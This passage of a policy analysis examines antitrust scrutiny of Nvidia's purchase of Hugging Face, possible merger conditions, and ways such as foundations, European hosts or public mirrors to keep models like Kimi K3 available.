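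The two views of Nvidia's influence are probably both right, but about different kinds of pressure. Nvidia has the money and the motive to resist a public ban that would reduce chip sales, as it did in July. It would lose very little by granting a private request to remove or hide one model, and outsiders might never find out.

Until the sale closes, American merger law forbids Nvidia to run Hugging Face, so Nvidia can't order it to remove a model. But Hugging Face's shareholders will receive their $11.9 billion only if the sale closes, so its managers already have a reason not to anger the officials reviewing the sale.

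### The American inquiry

On October 28, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether it would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. CNBC, citing one source, reported that the department had asked Nvidia for information about the effect on competitors, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

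Nvidia could hurt a competitor by delaying support for its chips, even without removing anything from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's software lets developers run the same model on several companies' chips, but someone has to adapt the software for each new model. If the version for AMD chips regularly came out four weeks after the version for Nvidia's, AMD's customers would miss two-thirds of the roughly six weeks when interest in a new model is highest.

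The department is also looking at Nvidia's earlier deals. Last December Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, and some specialists worried about losing access to it. Nvidia promised to keep the software open, much as it has with Hugging Face. In a $20 billion deal with the chip maker Groq, Nvidia licensed the company's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying it, and officials are reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

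The broader investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. Reuters found no indication that Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, was involved. The department may take no action, and no public information connects its questions to Chinese models.

### Possible European reviews

Neither European nor French authorities appear to have announced a review of the purchase by early December. An EU review is not automatic, but MLex expects Nvidia's promise of neutrality to be central to US and EU reviews (*Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*).

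The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies have large sales in the EU. The main test requires each to have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €129 million. An alternative test requires more than €100 million each, among other conditions, so Hugging Face would have to earn over three-quarters of its revenue in the EU to meet it. France's merger test also depends on sales in France.

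A national authority could still refer the case to the European Commission if its own law let it examine the merger. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia was buying Run:ai, a small Israeli software company. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Britain could also review the Hugging Face purchase, because a recent change in its merger law covers purchases of small companies by very large ones.

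France has a separate case against Nvidia. According to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025), the French competition authority raided the company's offices in September 2023 and later expressed concern about the AI industry's dependence on Nvidia's programming software. Kirkwood also lists inquiries in the EU, Britain, South Korea and China. These inquiries predate the Hugging Face purchase, so they aren't reviews of it.

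Nvidia has tried and failed to buy a neutral supplier before. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors use, for $40 billion. Next INpact's *Rachat d'ARM par NVIDIA* reported that Britain, the European Commission and the FTC all examined the deal. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, after the FTC sued to block it. Hugging Face's software is easier to copy than Arm's designs, so regulators may be less worried about this purchase.

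### Merger conditions as rules for a platform

A competition authority that objects to a merger can try to block it or settle with the companies on conditions. In the United States, the Justice Department usually files the settlement with a federal court. A judge decides whether it serves the public interest, and a company that breaks it can be held in contempt. The European Commission can make a company's promises binding and fine it for breaking them. Both authorities can appoint an outside monitor.

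Conditions could fill some of the gaps in Huang's pledges:

| Gap | Possible condition |
|---|---|
| Search and trending lists | Apply the same ranking rules to Nvidia's models as to everyone else's |
| Default settings | Make users choose a provider from a list in random order |
| Usage data | Keep competitors' private data away from Nvidia's chip and sales teams |
| Late support for other chips | Release software updates for all supported chips at the same time |

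A monitor with access to the ranking system could check whether Hugging Face was quietly hiding a model. If a condition of the purchase required Hugging Face to treat all developers equally, the company could cite that condition to refuse an official's informal request to rank Kimi K3 lower in search results. The condition would offer little protection against a new law or a sanctions order.

Officials could also use merger conditions to influence what a company carries. In June 2025 the FTC allowed two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on terms that restrict them from steering advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The agency presented this as a competition measure. An administration that wanted fewer Chinese models on Hugging Face would struggle to make the same argument, because removing competitors' models would normally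 reduce competition.

One country's conditions for approving a merger can also conflict with another country's restrictions. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on terms that included fair treatment of Chinese customers. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling them some products, and in September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law. Hugging Face could face a similar conflict if the European Commission made it promise to host every developer and the United States then banned Moonshot. As an American company, it would have to obey the ban and ask the Commission to waive that part of the promise.

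### A foundation, a European host or public mirrors

A non-profit foundation would not sell chips, so it would have no reason to favour one manufacturer. Large donors could afford to fund one. If Hugging Face's revenue covers its costs, as Delangue said, it costs at most about $150 million a year to run. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need to hold $3.75 billion to cover that, less than a third of what Nvidia agreed to pay. The foundation could also keep selling services, as Hugging Face does now, and would then need a much smaller endowment.

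An American foundation would still have to obey American sanctions. In October 2024 the developers of Linux, whose main sponsor is the US-based Linux Foundation, removed several Russians from the project's list of maintainers and cited legal compliance. Moving a foundation to Switzerland, as RISC-V did with its own, would help only if staff, servers and suppliers moved as well.

A European company with European staff and servers could legally keep Kimi K3 online after an American ban, though the American government could threaten it with sanctions or refuse licences for the chips it needed. The company would also have to obey EU orders about deepfake tools, which an American host might resist. Chinese laboratories already upload each new model to two platforms, so adding a third would take little work. Persuading users to look there would be harder while Hugging Face had most of the models.

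Public mirrors would cost much less than a new platform. Even if each of the 200 most downloaded models were as large as Kimi K3, together they would take up 312 terabytes, or about eleven 30-terabyte disks before backups. A national library or university computing centre could keep the collection and open it to the public only if the originals disappeared, which would avoid most traffic costs. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive started by the French research institute Inria, does something similar for source code, and its partners keep copies in other countries.

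Licences would allow the mirror to copy many models, but not those whose developers choose who may download them. The list of popular models also changes constantly, so the mirror would have to copy new ones within days of release. It would miss most derivatives unless it saved far more than 200 files.

A government can easily remove a model from a mirror it runs itself, so a French public mirror would protect users from an American order but not from a French one. If libraries in France, Japan and Brazil each kept a copy, the model would stay in public collections unless all three governments agreed to remove it.
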